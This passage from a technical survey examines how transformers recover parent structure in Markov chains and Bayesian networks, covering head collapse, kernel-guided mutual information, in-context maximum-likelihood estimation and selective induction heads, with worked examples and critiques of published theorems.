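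Yüksel and colleagues also prove stagewise convergence for a regression version of the task with independent inputs. Nearly identical heads move together towards the dominant pattern. Near that pattern, one head can move to a new one while the others compensate for its lost contribution. The proof doesn't cover two-layer counting circuits, but it gives a plausible reason for the separation. Once some heads supply the strongest parent, another copy adds little to the prediction, and moving a head to a neglected parent lowers the loss.

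Separation isn't guaranteed for every head. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, describe a similar sequence in which heads start out unspecialised, then align one after another with different signals, but they note that many heads remain redundant in practice. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) studies how many training samples a model needs before distinct heads emerge.

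### Head collapse

Cheng and colleagues start from a much simpler model. It has a single attention layer with $K$ heads, one for each parent, and it outputs the attention weights. The tokens affect training only through the objective, so the network amounts to $K$ tables of scores between positions. For 10 positions and two heads, there are 90 relevant scores. Positions can't attend to themselves, which avoids a problem that complicated the single-parent proof.

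An obvious objective extends the single-parent principle to several heads:

$$L = \frac{1}{KT}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\sum_{i,j} I_f(s_i;s_j)\, w^{\ell}_{ij},$$

where $w^\ell_{ij}$ is the attention of head $\ell$ from position $i$ to position $j$. Every head has the same incentives, so at each position all heads choose the token with the highest mutual information. Cheng and colleagues call this head collapse. In their experiments on a 10-node graph, both heads learned the same map, with the KL version of mutual information as well as the chi-squared version.

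A small graph shows that collapse is the correct maximum of this objective, not a failure of optimisation. Let nodes 1 and 2 be the parents of node 3, and nodes 1 and 3 the parents of node 4. Use kernel A from the previous section, which gives a 1 with probability 0.1, plus 0.2 if the older parent is 1 and 0.6 if the newer parent is 1. Draw nodes 1 and 2 from the stationary distribution of pairs, as Cheng and colleagues prescribe. The probability that two nodes hold the same token is then:

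| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 3 | 0.825 (older parent) | 0.875 (newer parent) | – |
| Node 4 | 0.795 (older parent) | 0.800 (not a parent) | 0.865 (newer parent) |

Node 3 has 0.33 bits of mutual information with node 1 and 0.46 bits with node 2. The total across heads is 0.91 bits if two heads attend to node 2, but only 0.79 if one head attends to each parent. The prediction loss does not favor putting both heads on node 2, because how much a head reduces the loss depends on the information the other heads already provide.

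Selecting the two most informative tokens instead of one wouldn't solve the problem. At node 4, those are nodes 3 and 2, but node 2 is not a parent. It is more informative than node 1 because it is closely related to both parents, nodes 1 and 3. In a tree, the data processing inequality guarantees that no other earlier token is more informative than the parent, but with several parents it guarantees only that the parents *together* are at least as informative as any other earlier token.

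### Kernel-guided mutual information

To prevent collapse, Cheng and colleagues tell each head what kind of dependence to look for. Let $M_\pi$ be the stationary distribution of a block of $K$ consecutive tokens in an ordinary order-$K$ chain with kernel $\pi$, and let $\mu$ be its distribution for a single token. The marginal kernel of parent $\ell$ averages the full kernel over the other parents:

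$$\pi^{\ell}(s'\mid s) = \sum_{u\,:\,u_\ell = s} \frac{M_\pi(u)}{\mu(s)}\,\pi(s'\mid u).$$

Under the marginal kernels of kernel A, the next token equals the older parent with probability 0.825 and the newer parent with probability 0.875.

Write $P_{ij}(s,s')$ for the probability that node $j$ holds $s$ and node $i$ holds $s'$. The kernel-guided mutual information (KG-MI) reweights each term of the ordinary mutual information by the ratio between the joint distribution that head $\ell$ expects and the actual one:

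$$\tilde I^{\ell}_f(i;j) = \mathbb E_\pi \sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu(s)\,\pi^\ell(s'\mid s)}{P_{ij}(s,s')}\;\mu(s)\mu(s')\, f\!\left(\frac{P_{ij}(s,s')}{\mu(s)\mu(s')}\right).$$

If the expected and actual distributions agree, the ratio is 1 and the score equals the ordinary mutual information. If the two nodes are independent, the score is zero. The new objective replaces $I_f$ with $\tilde I^\ell_f$, so different heads can now attend to different nodes.

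The choice $f(x)=x\log x$ gives the KL version. Let $R^\ell(s,s') = \mu(s)\,\pi^\ell(s'\mid s)$ be the distribution that head $\ell$ expects. The ratio's denominator cancels, and the score becomes

$$\tilde I^{\ell}_{\mathrm{KL}}(i;j) = \mathbb E_\pi \sum_{s,s'} R^\ell \log\frac{P_{ij}}{\mu\otimes\mu}
= \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(R^\ell\,\|\,\mu\otimes\mu\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(R^\ell\,\|\,P_{ij}\big)\Big].$$

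The first divergence is the same for every candidate $j$. By Gibbs' inequality, the second is never negative and is zero only when $P_{ij}=R^\ell$. The head therefore attends to the node whose joint distribution with node $i$ is closest to the expected distribution $R^\ell$, and no candidate can be closer than a parent that matches it exactly. This is the main argument behind Theorem IV.3, which states that under the KL version, head $\ell$ attends to parent $\ell$.

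The chi-squared version has no such property. It uses $f(x)=x^2-x$, which gives

$$\tilde I^{\ell}_{\chi^2}(i;j) = \mathbb E_\pi\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi^\ell(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\,P_{ij}(s,s') - 1 .$$

This has the same form as the score $g_{ij}$ from the single-parent gradient, with the marginal kernel in place of the full one. It increases with the strength of dependence in the expected direction, rather than with closeness to the expected distribution. For kernel A, if agreement has probability $m$ under the marginal kernel and the two nodes actually agree with probability $q$, the score is $(2m-1)(2q-1)$. Both heads have $m$ above one half, so the score for each is highest at the node with the largest $q$. At node 3, this is node 2 for both heads, so they collapse again. With a vocabulary of three or more tokens, dependence can take different forms and the heads can separate, but Cheng and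 colleagues prove recovery only for the KL version.

They also assume that different parents have distinct marginal kernels. This excludes kernel B from the previous section, in which neither parent alone is informative, so both marginal kernels are those of a fair coin. Distinctness isn't quite enough, because if only one parent is uninformative by itself, the kernels are distinct but that parent's score is zero, the same as any unrelated node's.

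### The convergence theorems

All attention scores start at zero, and gradient ascent works from estimates of the KG-MI. For head $\ell$ at node $i$, let $\Delta$ be the information gap between the highest-scoring node and the runner-up. Theorem IV.2 requires the estimates to be accurate to within $\Delta/4$. The head then puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on the highest-scoring node after

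$$\frac{4KT}{\eta\,\Delta}\Big(i\log i + \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The two terms correspond to two phases. If the best node has attention $a$, each step increases its lead in attention score by at least $\frac{\eta}{2KT}\,a(1-a)\Delta$. In the first phase, $a$ is between $1/i$ and $1/2$, so each step adds at least $\eta\Delta/(4KTi)$. A lead of $\log i$ is enough to raise $a$ to $1/2$, which gives the first term. In the second phase, progress slows because $1-a$ is small, and the second term bounds the time until $a$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$.

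Theorem IV.1 combines all nodes and heads. For a fixed accuracy, the objective comes close to its maximum within $O(KT^2\log T/(\eta\Delta))$ steps, where $\Delta$ is now the smallest gap in the graph. At the roots, the theory predicts almost uniform attention, since all scores there are zero apart from estimation error.

The bound is polynomial, but it is a poor measure of how hard the problem is. It sets no upper limit on the learning rate $\eta$, and making $\eta$ ten times as large cuts the number of steps by a factor of ten. The factor $KT$ appears only because the objective averages over heads and positions. More importantly, the objective is linear in the attention weights, so once the KG-MI values are known, picking the largest one in each row gives the optimum. The theorems assume these values are already available, although obtaining them is the hard part.

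Training recovers only the parents' positions and their order, not the joint kernel. The objective requires the marginal kernels, or data from which to estimate them. Kernel B has the same marginal kernels as independent coin flips, so marginal kernels don't determine a joint kernel. To predict the next token, the network would still need something like the second layer of Nichani and colleagues, which matches complete histories and counts what followed them.

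### The ten-node experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on graphs built from a 10-node unit, in which two nodes are roots and the other eight have two parents each. The vocabulary had three tokens. They used one fixed transition kernel instead of drawing a new one for each sequence, so the experiments test graph recovery, not in-context learning.

Both versions of KG-MI recovered all 16 arrows. For the KL version, the researchers supplied the exact population values, so this run tests only the optimisation. For the chi-squared version, they used estimates from sampled sequences. The success of the chi-squared run shows that the heads can separate on a three-token kernel, though no theorem guarantees it.

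To vary $T$ without changing the information gap, they joined copies of the basic sequence. The number of training steps grew linearly with $T^2\log T$ and with $1/\Delta$, consistent with the bound. They then compared several choices of $f$ and found that training was faster when the gap was larger. Of three versions compared at $T=100$, chi-squared was the fastest and KL, the only one with a recovery theorem, was the slowest. However, multiplying $f$ by ten makes the gap ten times larger without changing which node scores highest, so some of the difference between divergences may be due only to scale, which a different learning rate would remove.

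The final experiment compares the method with five established algorithms on five datasets of 10,000 samples each. F1 combines the share of true arrows that an algorithm finds with the share of its reported arrows that are true. An edge error is a missing, extra or reversed arrow.

| Method | F1 | Edge errors | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS (continuous optimisation) | 0.21 | 22.2 | 7.28 |
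| PC (independence tests) | 0.27 | 11.6 | 0.096 |
| MMHC (hybrid search) | 0.58 | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| HC (greedy search) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.13 |
| A* search | 1.00 | 0 | 1.11 |
| KG-MI, KL version | 1.00 | 0 | 0.057 |

The KG-MI method matches the accuracy of HC and A* and is about 20 times as fast. However, Cheng and colleagues do not say whether its time of 0.057 seconds includes estimating the KG-MI from the samples, and they describe an estimation procedure only for the chi-squared version. Counting the joint frequencies of 45 pairs of nodes needn't take long, so the method might still be faster with that step included. A bigger problem is that HC and A* received the order of the nodes but not the marginal kernels, which the KG-MI objective requires.

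Another experiment included nodes with one parent as well as nodes with two. At two of the three single-parent nodes, both heads concentrated on the parent. At the third, one head concentrated on the parent and the other spread its attention over irrelevant nodes. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an extra head always either duplicates a true parent or spreads its attention, so keeping only the heads with concentrated attention recovers the true parents.

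This is not true in general. Suppose the next token is 1 with probability 0.175, plus 0.6 if the older parent is 1, plus 0.05 if the newer parent is 1. Under their rule for smaller families, a node with only the older parent matches that parent with probability 0.8. In a line of five such nodes, node 5 agrees with nodes 4, 3, 2 and 1 with probabilities 0.8, 0.68, 0.608 and 0.565. The spare head attends to positions that fit the newer parent's marginal kernel, which gives agreement with probability 0.5625. It therefore concentrates on node 1, four steps back, and keeping the concentrated heads would add a false arrow.

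### Marginal kernels on an irregular graph

Theorem IV.3 requires the expected distribution $R^\ell$ to equal the actual joint distribution of each node and its $\ell$-th parent. The four-node graph violates this condition. Kernel A's marginal kernel for the older parent gives an agreement probability of 0.825, which is correct at node 3, but the actual probability at node 4 is 0.795. They differ because the marginal kernel averages over the other parent as if the two parents were neighbours in a stationary chain, but node 4's parents, nodes 1 and 3, are less closely related.

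The difference is small but changes the result. These KL scores at node 4, in bits, are calculated directly from Cheng and colleagues' definitions and do not appear in their paper.

| Head | Node 1 (older parent) | Node 2 (not a parent) | Node 3 (newer parent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older parent, expects 0.825 | 0.3268 | **0.3281** | 0.3218 |
| Newer parent, expects 0.875 | 0.4246 | 0.4281 | **0.4558** |

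The head for the newer parent selects the correct parent, but the head for the older parent incorrectly selects node 2, because an agreement probability of 0.800 is closer to 0.825 than 0.795 is. Kernel A has only positive probabilities and distinct marginal kernels, so this is a counterexample to Theorem IV.3 as stated.

The proof of the theorem also assumes that every node has the stationary distribution $\mu$. The appendix proves this for ordinary chains and states that the extension to general graphs follows. The assumption holds for kernel A because the two tokens are interchangeable, but it fails for a kernel that gives a 1 with probability 0.9 if both parents are 1, 0.5 if only the newer parent is 1, and 0.1 otherwise. With this kernel, a token in the stationary chain is 1 with probability 0.375, but node 4 is 1 with probability 0.365.

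Theorems IV.1 and IV.2 still hold, because they concern only the convergence of attention to the highest-scoring node. The experimental results are also unaffected, because the true parents did score highest on the 10-node graph. The recovery theorem remains valid when the parents of every node have the joint distribution $M_\pi$, as they do in a stationary chain of order $K$, and the highest-scoring node is unique.

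A simple repair is to define a separate marginal kernel for each node from its actual joint distribution with each parent. The value used by the head for the older parent would then be 0.795 at node 4, and by Gibbs' inequality the head would select node 1. But node 1's lead over node 2 would be only 0.0001 bits. With a learning rate of 10, the convergence bound allows about 1.2 million steps for that head to reach 90% attention on this four-node graph. The repair also requires much more prior knowledge, since the objective would have to contain the correct pairwise table for every parent-child link that training is supposed to discover.

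### Estimating the scores from data

For the chi-squared version, Cheng and colleagues give an estimator and a lemma on how much data it needs. They append $K$ uniformly random tokens to each sequence, then one token drawn from the kernel with those $K$ tokens as its parents. The added tokens provide labelled examples of parent and child. The estimator compares each pair of nodes in the sequence with the labelled pair, much as the single-parent gradient compares each pair with the last token and its successor.

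A uniformly random token gives the correct row of the kernel when there is one parent, but the wrong average when there are several, because the definition weights the other parents by $M_\pi$ while the added tokens are independent. For kernel A, the estimator therefore converges to a marginal kernel of 0.6 for the older parent instead of 0.825, and more data can't remove this error. At node 3, the error changes the older-parent head's score for node 1 from 0.42 to 0.13.

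In this example the bias leaves the chi-squared ranking unchanged, because it multiplies all of a head's scores by the same factor. In the KL version, however, the expected value for the newer parent's head would be 0.8 instead of 0.875, so both heads would select node 1 at node 3. Drawing the added tokens jointly from $M_\pi$ and adjusting the weights accordingly would correct the estimator.

Even without the bias, the lemma's requirements are enormous. Let every transition probability exceed $\gamma/S$, and let $L$ be the largest number of nodes at any one distance from a given node. The effective sequence length is then at least $T(1-\lambda)/L$, where $\lambda$ bounds how much of the dependence survives each arrow. The estimator divides by token frequencies within the sequence and adds a small constant $\kappa$ to avoid dividing by zero. Up to a constant factor, the proof bounds the error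 from finite length by

$$\frac{L S^4}{\kappa\, T\, \gamma^3} + \frac{S^3\kappa}{\gamma^2}.$$

For $L=2$, a target error of $\epsilon=0.05$, and $S=3$ and $\gamma=0.3$, which roughly fit the kernel in the experiments, the proof's choice of $\kappa=\gamma^2\epsilon/(4S^3)$ is about $4\times10^{-5}$. Keeping the bound below $\epsilon/2$ then requires sequences of about $10^{10}$ tokens, ignoring the constant, whereas the main experiment succeeded with sequences of 10 tokens. $L=2$ is a generous choice, since some nodes in the 10-node graph have five others at distance two.

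The number of sequences required is just as unrealistic. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest value a single observation can take, here about $S/\kappa = 72{,}000$. For 95% confidence about one pair of nodes, that gives roughly $10^{13}$ sequences. These figures come from a worst-case argument and don't show what the method needs in practice, so the lemma establishes only that the requirement is polynomial.

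The lemma's proof also uses a doubtful bound on how strongly two nodes depend on each other. The proof multiplies marginal kernels along the shortest path between them and ignores all other paths. For kernel B in an ordinary order-2 chain, this product implies that tokens three positions apart are independent, but they agree 82% of the time. Kernel B violates the assumption of distinct marginal kernels, but a slightly altered version satisfies it and has nearly the same dependence. A bound that decays more slowly might still support the lemma.

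### Finding parents through a trained predictor

Pairwise scores have trouble with several parents because they ignore what the other parents contribute. A different approach first trains a predictor on the whole past and then measures how much each earlier value affects its prediction. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, do this for time series of several continuous variables. They prove that an earlier value $x_j$ is a parent of $x_i$ exactly when

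$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(\partial_{x_j}\log p(x_i\mid \text{past})\big)^2\Big] > 0 .$$

The theorem assumes that hidden variables create no false dependence, that variables don't affect each other within the same time step, that the model's window includes every parent, and that no dependencies cancel exactly. In practice, the researchers train a transformer to forecast the series, trace each prediction back to the inputs using an approximate gradient, and keep the $k$ strongest inputs for each variable. In simulations, this matched or outperformed established methods. The recovered graph identifies each parent variable and its lag, but the transformer is trained to forecast the series, not to estimate a new discrete kernel in context.

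Wang and colleagues advise against using raw attention weights as the graph. In a deep network, each position's vector already mixes information from many others, so a position can receive strong attention even if its original token has little effect. This problem doesn't arise in the one-layer model of Cheng and colleagues, which outputs the attention weights themselves, or in the first layer of the disentangled transformers of Nichani and colleagues, where each position still holds only its own token.

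The discrete counterpart of this test easily identifies the parents in kernel B. Changing either parent while holding the other fixed moves the probability of a 1 between 0.1 and 0.9, and changing the token at lag 3 with both parents fixed has no effect. But the predictor must first learn how the parents act together, which requires enough data to cover their joint histories.

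## Several samples of one network in the prompt

A prompt can hold many complete samples of the same small network instead of one long sequence. Each variable then has a fixed position in every sample, so a model can compare its values across samples. Using many samples also solves the problem with star-shaped graphs, because each sample gives the root a new value.

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph with a separate probability table for each variable given its parents. In *Transformers Simulate MLE for Sequence Generation in Bayesian Networks*, Cao, He and colleagues (2025) keep the graph fixed and draw new probabilities for each prompt. Wei and colleagues instead use one transition kernel for the whole data set and a new tree of parents for each prompt.

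### Five samples of three variables

Take five samples of three binary variables, and a new sample whose last value is missing:

| Sample | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New | 0 | 1 | ? |

Suppose the true graph is the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$. In the setting of Cao and colleagues, the model has learned these arrows in training but not the probabilities. To predict $X_3$, it uses the samples in which $X_2$ is 1, because $X_2$ is 1 in the new sample. These are samples 2, 3 and 5, where $X_3$ is 1, 1 and 0, so the estimated probability that $X_3=1$ is 2/3. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were both parents of $X_3$, only sample 2 would match the new sample on both, and the estimate would be 1.

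The model can also generate a whole new sample, one variable at a time. $X_1$ is 0 in two of the five samples, and in one of those two $X_2$ is 1. The model therefore generates 0, 1, 1 with probability $\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac{2}{15}$.

In the setting of Wei and colleagues, the kernel is known but each variable's parent is not. Suppose each variable copies its parent with probability 0.8, and the parent of $X_3$ is equally likely to be $X_1$ or $X_2$ a priori. $X_3$ agrees with $X_1$ in two of the five samples and with $X_2$ in four, so the likelihoods are $0.8^2\cdot0.2^3 = 0.00512$ and $0.8^4\cdot0.2 = 0.08192$. Their ratio is 16, so $X_2$ is the parent with probability 16/17, or about 0.94. Only samples 2 and 4 affect this ratio, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are equal in the other three. When $X_1=0$ and $X_2=1$, averaging over both possible parents gives $X_3=1$ a probability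 of $\tfrac{16}{17}\cdot0.8+\tfrac1{17}\cdot0.2 \approx 0.76$.

### A fixed graph with new probabilities

Here the count estimator is also the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the choice of probabilities that makes the observed samples most likely. Cao and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can compute it for any Bayesian network. Each sample forms one column of the input, with its variables stacked on top of each other, and a marker indicates which variable to predict. With $M$ variables of $d$ values each, a column has $(2M+1)d$ entries, or 14 in the example. The construction has three steps:

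1. The feed-forward part of the first layer erases everything in each column except the target variable and its parents. Its weights contain the graph. In the example, it erases $X_1$.
2. The attention part of the second layer compares the new sample with every complete one. A sample's score is a constant $c$ times the number of parents whose values agree. The marker lowers the new sample's own score, so it doesn't count itself as a match.
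3. The output layer reads off the average value of the target over the matching samples.

The first layer's attention and the second layer's feed-forward part do nothing. An induction head needs an extra attention layer to bring each parent's token next to its child's, but here the two tokens already share a column.

For any $\varepsilon>0$, the theorem gives weights that bring the prediction within $\varepsilon$ of the MLE in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. The same weights work for every variable in the network. The constant $c$ grows only logarithmically, as $3\log(MdN/\varepsilon)$ for $N$ samples.

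Cao and colleagues also bound the norm of the feed-forward matrix by $2\sqrt{D+1}$, where $D$ is the largest number of parents any node has. This bound doesn't account for the number of children. If one root has 99 children and $D = 1$, the formula gives 2.8, but the matrix in the construction has a norm of at least 20. The accuracy guarantee does not depend on the bound.

More importantly, at least one sample must match the parents' values. In a tree, this almost always holds because, apart from the small error $\varepsilon$, the model generates a parent's value only if some sample contains it. With two parents, the model can generate a pair of values when no sample contains both, and the MLE is then undefined.

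### Experiments with small networks

Cao and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on a chain, a tree and a more general graph, all with binary variables. For each graph, they generated 50,000 sets of probability tables and put 100 samples in each prompt. They introduced the variables one at a time during training, adding the next once the loss was low enough. They compared the results with the MLE for the true graph and with a naive estimator that treats all earlier variables as parents.

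The transformers performed about as well as the MLE for the true graph, and needed fewer samples than the naive estimator on variables where the two estimators differ. With few samples, they sometimes beat the MLE. The MLE makes no prediction when no sample matches, whereas the transformer can use what it learned about typical tables. The transformers also worked with numbers of samples other than the 100 used in training.

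Only one of the variables reported from the general graph tests whether the model can select several parents. It has two parents and one irrelevant predecessor, so the naive estimator distinguishes eight histories instead of four. Another variable has two parents and no other predecessors, so the two estimators are identical.

Accuracy also doesn't require precise probabilities, because a prediction counts as correct whenever the outcome with the highest predicted probability occurs. Cao and colleagues drew every probability from 0.15–0.3 or 0.7–0.85, so a model can identify the more likely outcome with only a rough estimate. With 25 matching samples and a true probability of 0.775, simple counting favors the less likely outcome in under 1% of cases. The experiments therefore support the claim that transformers learn which variables matter, but they provide less evidence about whether the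 predicted probabilities match the MLE, which is what the theorem guarantees.

The number of samples per training prompt mattered more than the architecture. Models trained with 5 or 10 samples failed to learn the two-parent variable that has an irrelevant predecessor, and they did worse than the naive estimator on long prompts. Models trained with 200 or 400 samples learned it, even though finding the graph improves predictions only slightly over the naive estimator at that length. Ten samples were enough for the tree. Models with one, two and six layers behaved similarly, as did models with one to eight heads. One layer may suffice because the experimental layers, as described, apply their feed-forward part before attention, so the whole construction can fit in a single layer.

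In a test on US census data, Cao and colleagues treated each combination of state and year as a network with its own probabilities. They trained a model on 49 states and used it to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000. Accuracy rose as the prompt grew from 5 to 600 people, with no change to the weights, so the model was using the prompt. But nobody knows the true graph, so the test can't show whether the model found the right parents.

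*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) studies generation from continuous distributions instead of tables. Its model was trained on the outline and eyes of a drawn face, but not the mouth. When given points from the mouth, it generated new points along the same curve.

### A fixed kernel with a new tree

In the task studied by Wei et al., each sample has $H$ positions, and each position after the first has one parent, chosen uniformly from the earlier positions. The prompt contains $L$ complete samples from the same tree, followed by a new sample to predict token by token. Nichani et al. and Cheng et al. recovered a fixed graph through the weights, but here the graph changes with every prompt, so the model has to represent it in its activations.

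Wei and colleagues construct a solution with two attention layers. The first layer has $L$ heads, one for each complete sample. At position $h$ of the new sample, head $l$ copies the token at position $h$ of its sample, which gives position $h$ a list of the $L$ earlier values of its variable. For $X_3$ in the example, the list is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

The second layer compares this list with the list at each earlier position $j$. Its weight matrix contains a copy of $\log\pi$ for every sample, so the attention score is the log-likelihood of $j$ being the parent:

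$$w_{hj} = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\pi(x_h^l\mid x_j^l)\big)}{\sum_{i<h}\exp\big(\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\pi(x_h^l\mid x_i^l)\big)} .$$

By Bayes' rule, this is exactly the posterior probability that $j$ is the parent of $h$, because the prior is uniform and the factors for all other positions cancel. The layer then uses these weights to combine the kernel rows for the tokens in the new sample. Wei and colleagues call this Bayesian model averaging, which weights each candidate model's prediction by that model's posterior probability.

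The attention weights are exact posteriors, but the final prediction differs from the Bayesian average. The second layer averages the logarithms of the kernel's entries and the output softmax exponentiates the result, which gives a normalised geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one. In the example the difference is small: the construction predicts 0.77 and the Bayesian average is 0.76. It can be much larger. If two parents in a binary network are equally likely, and the next value has probability 0.9 under one and 0.001 under the other, the construction predicts 0.09 and the Bayesian average is 0.45. The difference disappears once the samples identify the parent.

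| | Cao and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in the weights | The graph | The transition kernel |
| Estimated from the prompt | A probability table for each variable | The parent of each position |
| Parents per variable | Any number in the theorem, two for some variables in the experiments | One |
| Proved about training | Nothing | The direction of the gradient at the start |

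The second model is limited to data from the kernel stored in its weights. Suppose the stored kernel copies the parent with probability 0.8, but in the test data each variable differs from its parent with probability 0.8. In a chain, $X_3$ then agrees with $X_2$ only 20% of the time and with $X_1$ 68% of the time, so the model will select the grandparent with high confidence.

The construction also doesn't extend easily to several parents. Attention gives one weight to each position, but with two parents the posterior requires a weight for each pair of positions. At position 9, there are 8 earlier positions but 28 pairs of them.

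### How fast the error falls

Wei and colleagues prove that the attention on the true parent converges to 1 as $L$ grows. They assume that every transition has positive probability, that every token can occur at every position, and that parent and child are dependent. The samples need not start from the stationary distribution.

Let $\Delta_j$ be the difference between the average log-likelihood of the true parent and that of another position $j$. A strict form of the data processing inequality guarantees $\Delta_j > 0$. By the law of large numbers, the ratio of the wrong position's weight to the true parent's is roughly $e^{-L\Delta_j}$ in a typical prompt, so the error falls exponentially with the number of samples $L$.

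For the chain with copying probability 0.8, $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ in only 20% of samples, and in those $X_3$ agrees with $X_2$ 80% of the time. Typical odds in favour of the true parent after $L$ samples are therefore $4^{0.12L}$, which is 2.3 for five samples, 28 for 20 and 4,096 for 50. The five samples in the table are unusually informative, since they give odds of 16.

The average error falls more slowly than these typical odds suggest, because some prompts are misleading. Wei and colleagues give no rate for it, but a standard bound for two candidate parents is

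$$\mathbb E[\text{weight on the wrong parent}] \le \tfrac12\,\rho^L,\qquad \rho = \mathbb E\sum_s\sqrt{\pi(s\mid x_1)\,\pi(s\mid x_2)} .$$

Here $\rho$ is 0.96, so the bound is 22% for 20 samples, 6.5% for 50 and 0.8% for 100. After five samples, the exact average is 35%.

### What training finds

Wei and colleagues prove only one theorem about training, and it concerns the first gradient. They assume that the first layer already copies correctly, that the output weights already contain the kernel, and that the second layer starts with uniform attention. Under these assumptions, increasing the true parent's attention score reduces the loss fastest. The gradient with respect to position $j$'s score is proportional to the same quantity $g_{hj}$ as in the single-parent analysis.

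However, training can't adjust these scores directly, because one matrix produces the scores for every tree. The theorem doesn't show that gradient steps on that matrix lead to $\log\pi$, so it is much weaker than the convergence theorem of Nichani and colleagues for a fixed tree.

Trained models learned much of the construction. With 10 samples, 10 positions and five tokens, the second layer's attention closely resembled the true tree. But after 1,024 steps, the average of $-\log w$, where $w$ is the weight on the true parent, was still 0.95, compared with 0.35 for the exact posterior. These averages correspond to typical weights of roughly 0.4 and 0.7. Three of the model's ten heads did not learn to copy. If each of the others copied one sample, the model used at most seven of the ten samples, which would explain part of the gap.

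When Wei and colleagues fixed the first layer to the correct copying pattern, the learned second layer came close to the exact posterior. Its matrix matched $\log\pi$ up to a constant for each child token. This constant has no effect because it raises the scores of all candidate parents equally. The match held for vocabularies of 10, 30 and 50 tokens, but it was worse when the output weights were also trainable. The researchers then used the learned matrix with different numbers of samples and got similarly good results. The construction needs a head for every sample, so this doesn't mean that one network can handle prompts of any length.

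More standard transformers, with feed-forward layers and learned position vectors, also approached the exact posterior on samples of five positions. The construction can't represent the posterior exactly for continuous vectors with Gaussian noise, because the log-likelihood then includes the squared length of each candidate parent's vector, which an attention score that multiplies parent and child can't supply.

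Structure that changes between prompts can require a deeper network. Feder and Urbanke tested this with single sequences in which each of 16 tokens stood for a pair of values from two independent chains. The assignment of tokens to pairs changed with each sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayes-optimal predictor lost 0.038 bits per token relative to the true probabilities. Two-layer transformers lost 0.13 to 0.14 bits, slightly more than a Bayesian predictor that did not use the pair structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040 bits.

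### Shuffled variables and unknown networks

Both constructions require each variable to have a fixed position. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) object in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* that in such experiments an attention pattern can match the causal graph simply because the task ties causes to positions. They trained two-layer transformers with about 4,000 parameters on samples from three networks, each with one cause, two effects and its own set of tokens. They shuffled the three tokens in every sample.

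For one network, the models were never trained to infer the cause from both effects. Their predictions in these cases were less accurate than elsewhere, but still far closer to the Bayesian answer than a random baseline was. The models had apparently learned to combine evidence by training on the other two networks, and this carried over. However, the probabilities stayed the same throughout training, so the models could store them instead of estimating them from the prompt.

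Roy and Karmakar (2026), in *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, study prompts in which both the graph and its parameters are new, which neither Cao and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues consider. The variables are continuous and linearly related, and each can have any number of parents. The prompt contains the sample covariances and a current guess at the graph. A transformer with hand-set weights then performs one step of a standard algorithm that improves the fit and penalises cycles. For up to 16 variables, one step takes 16 layers, and a full solution requires many steps.

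The transformer reproduces the algorithm's steps exactly, including those that lead to a wrong graph. Roy and Karmakar also trained ordinary attention models to perform the step, but these did not learn it reliably or generalise to larger graphs.

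## Parents that change from one sequence to the next

Wei and colleagues give the model several samples of an unknown tree. A single sequence can be enough if the same lag applies at every position, because almost every token then provides evidence about the lag. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studies this case by fixing one transition kernel and a set of candidate lags throughout training, then choosing one of those lags at random for each sequence. With lag 2, for example, the odd and even positions form two independent chains with the same kernel. The first few tokens, as many as the largest candidate lag, are independent draws from the stationary distribution. The model can store the kernel and the candidate lags in its weights, but has to infer each sequence's lag from the prompt.

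A sequence with lag 5 is also a chain of order 5, so a count estimator with five-token histories could in principle predict it without knowing the lag. But with five possible tokens, there are 3,125 such histories, and the experiments' prompts have only 128 tokens.

### Six tokens and two candidate lags

This example uses the earlier two-token kernel, which moves from A to B with probability 0.3 and from B to A with probability 0.1. The candidate lags are 1 and 2, and the prompt is B A B B A B.

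| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | B | A | B | B | A | B |
| Probability if the lag is 1 | – | – | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability if the lag is 2 | – | – | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of lag 2 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first two tokens have the same probability under both lags, so that factor cancels. The likelihood of the other four is 0.0081 for lag 1 and 0.0243 for lag 2. Lag 2 is therefore three times as likely as lag 1, so its posterior probability is 3/4.

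The next token's parent is the B at position 6 if the lag is 1 and the A at position 5 if the lag is 2. The Bayes-optimal predictor averages over the two possibilities and gives B a probability of $\tfrac14\cdot0.9+\tfrac34\cdot0.3=0.45$. A maximum likelihood predictor uses only the more likely lag and gives 0.3.

As in the tree example, only positions whose candidate parents differ provide evidence, so some lags are harder to recognise than others. Neighbouring tokens are independent and differ 37.5% of the time when the true lag is 2, but they differ only 15% of the time when it is 1. After 20 scored tokens, the typical odds in favour of the true lag are about 940 to 1 for lag 2 and only 15 to 1 for lag 1.

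### Scoring every lag and copying from the best

D'Angelo and colleagues construct a three-layer disentangled transformer that infers the lag and then uses it:

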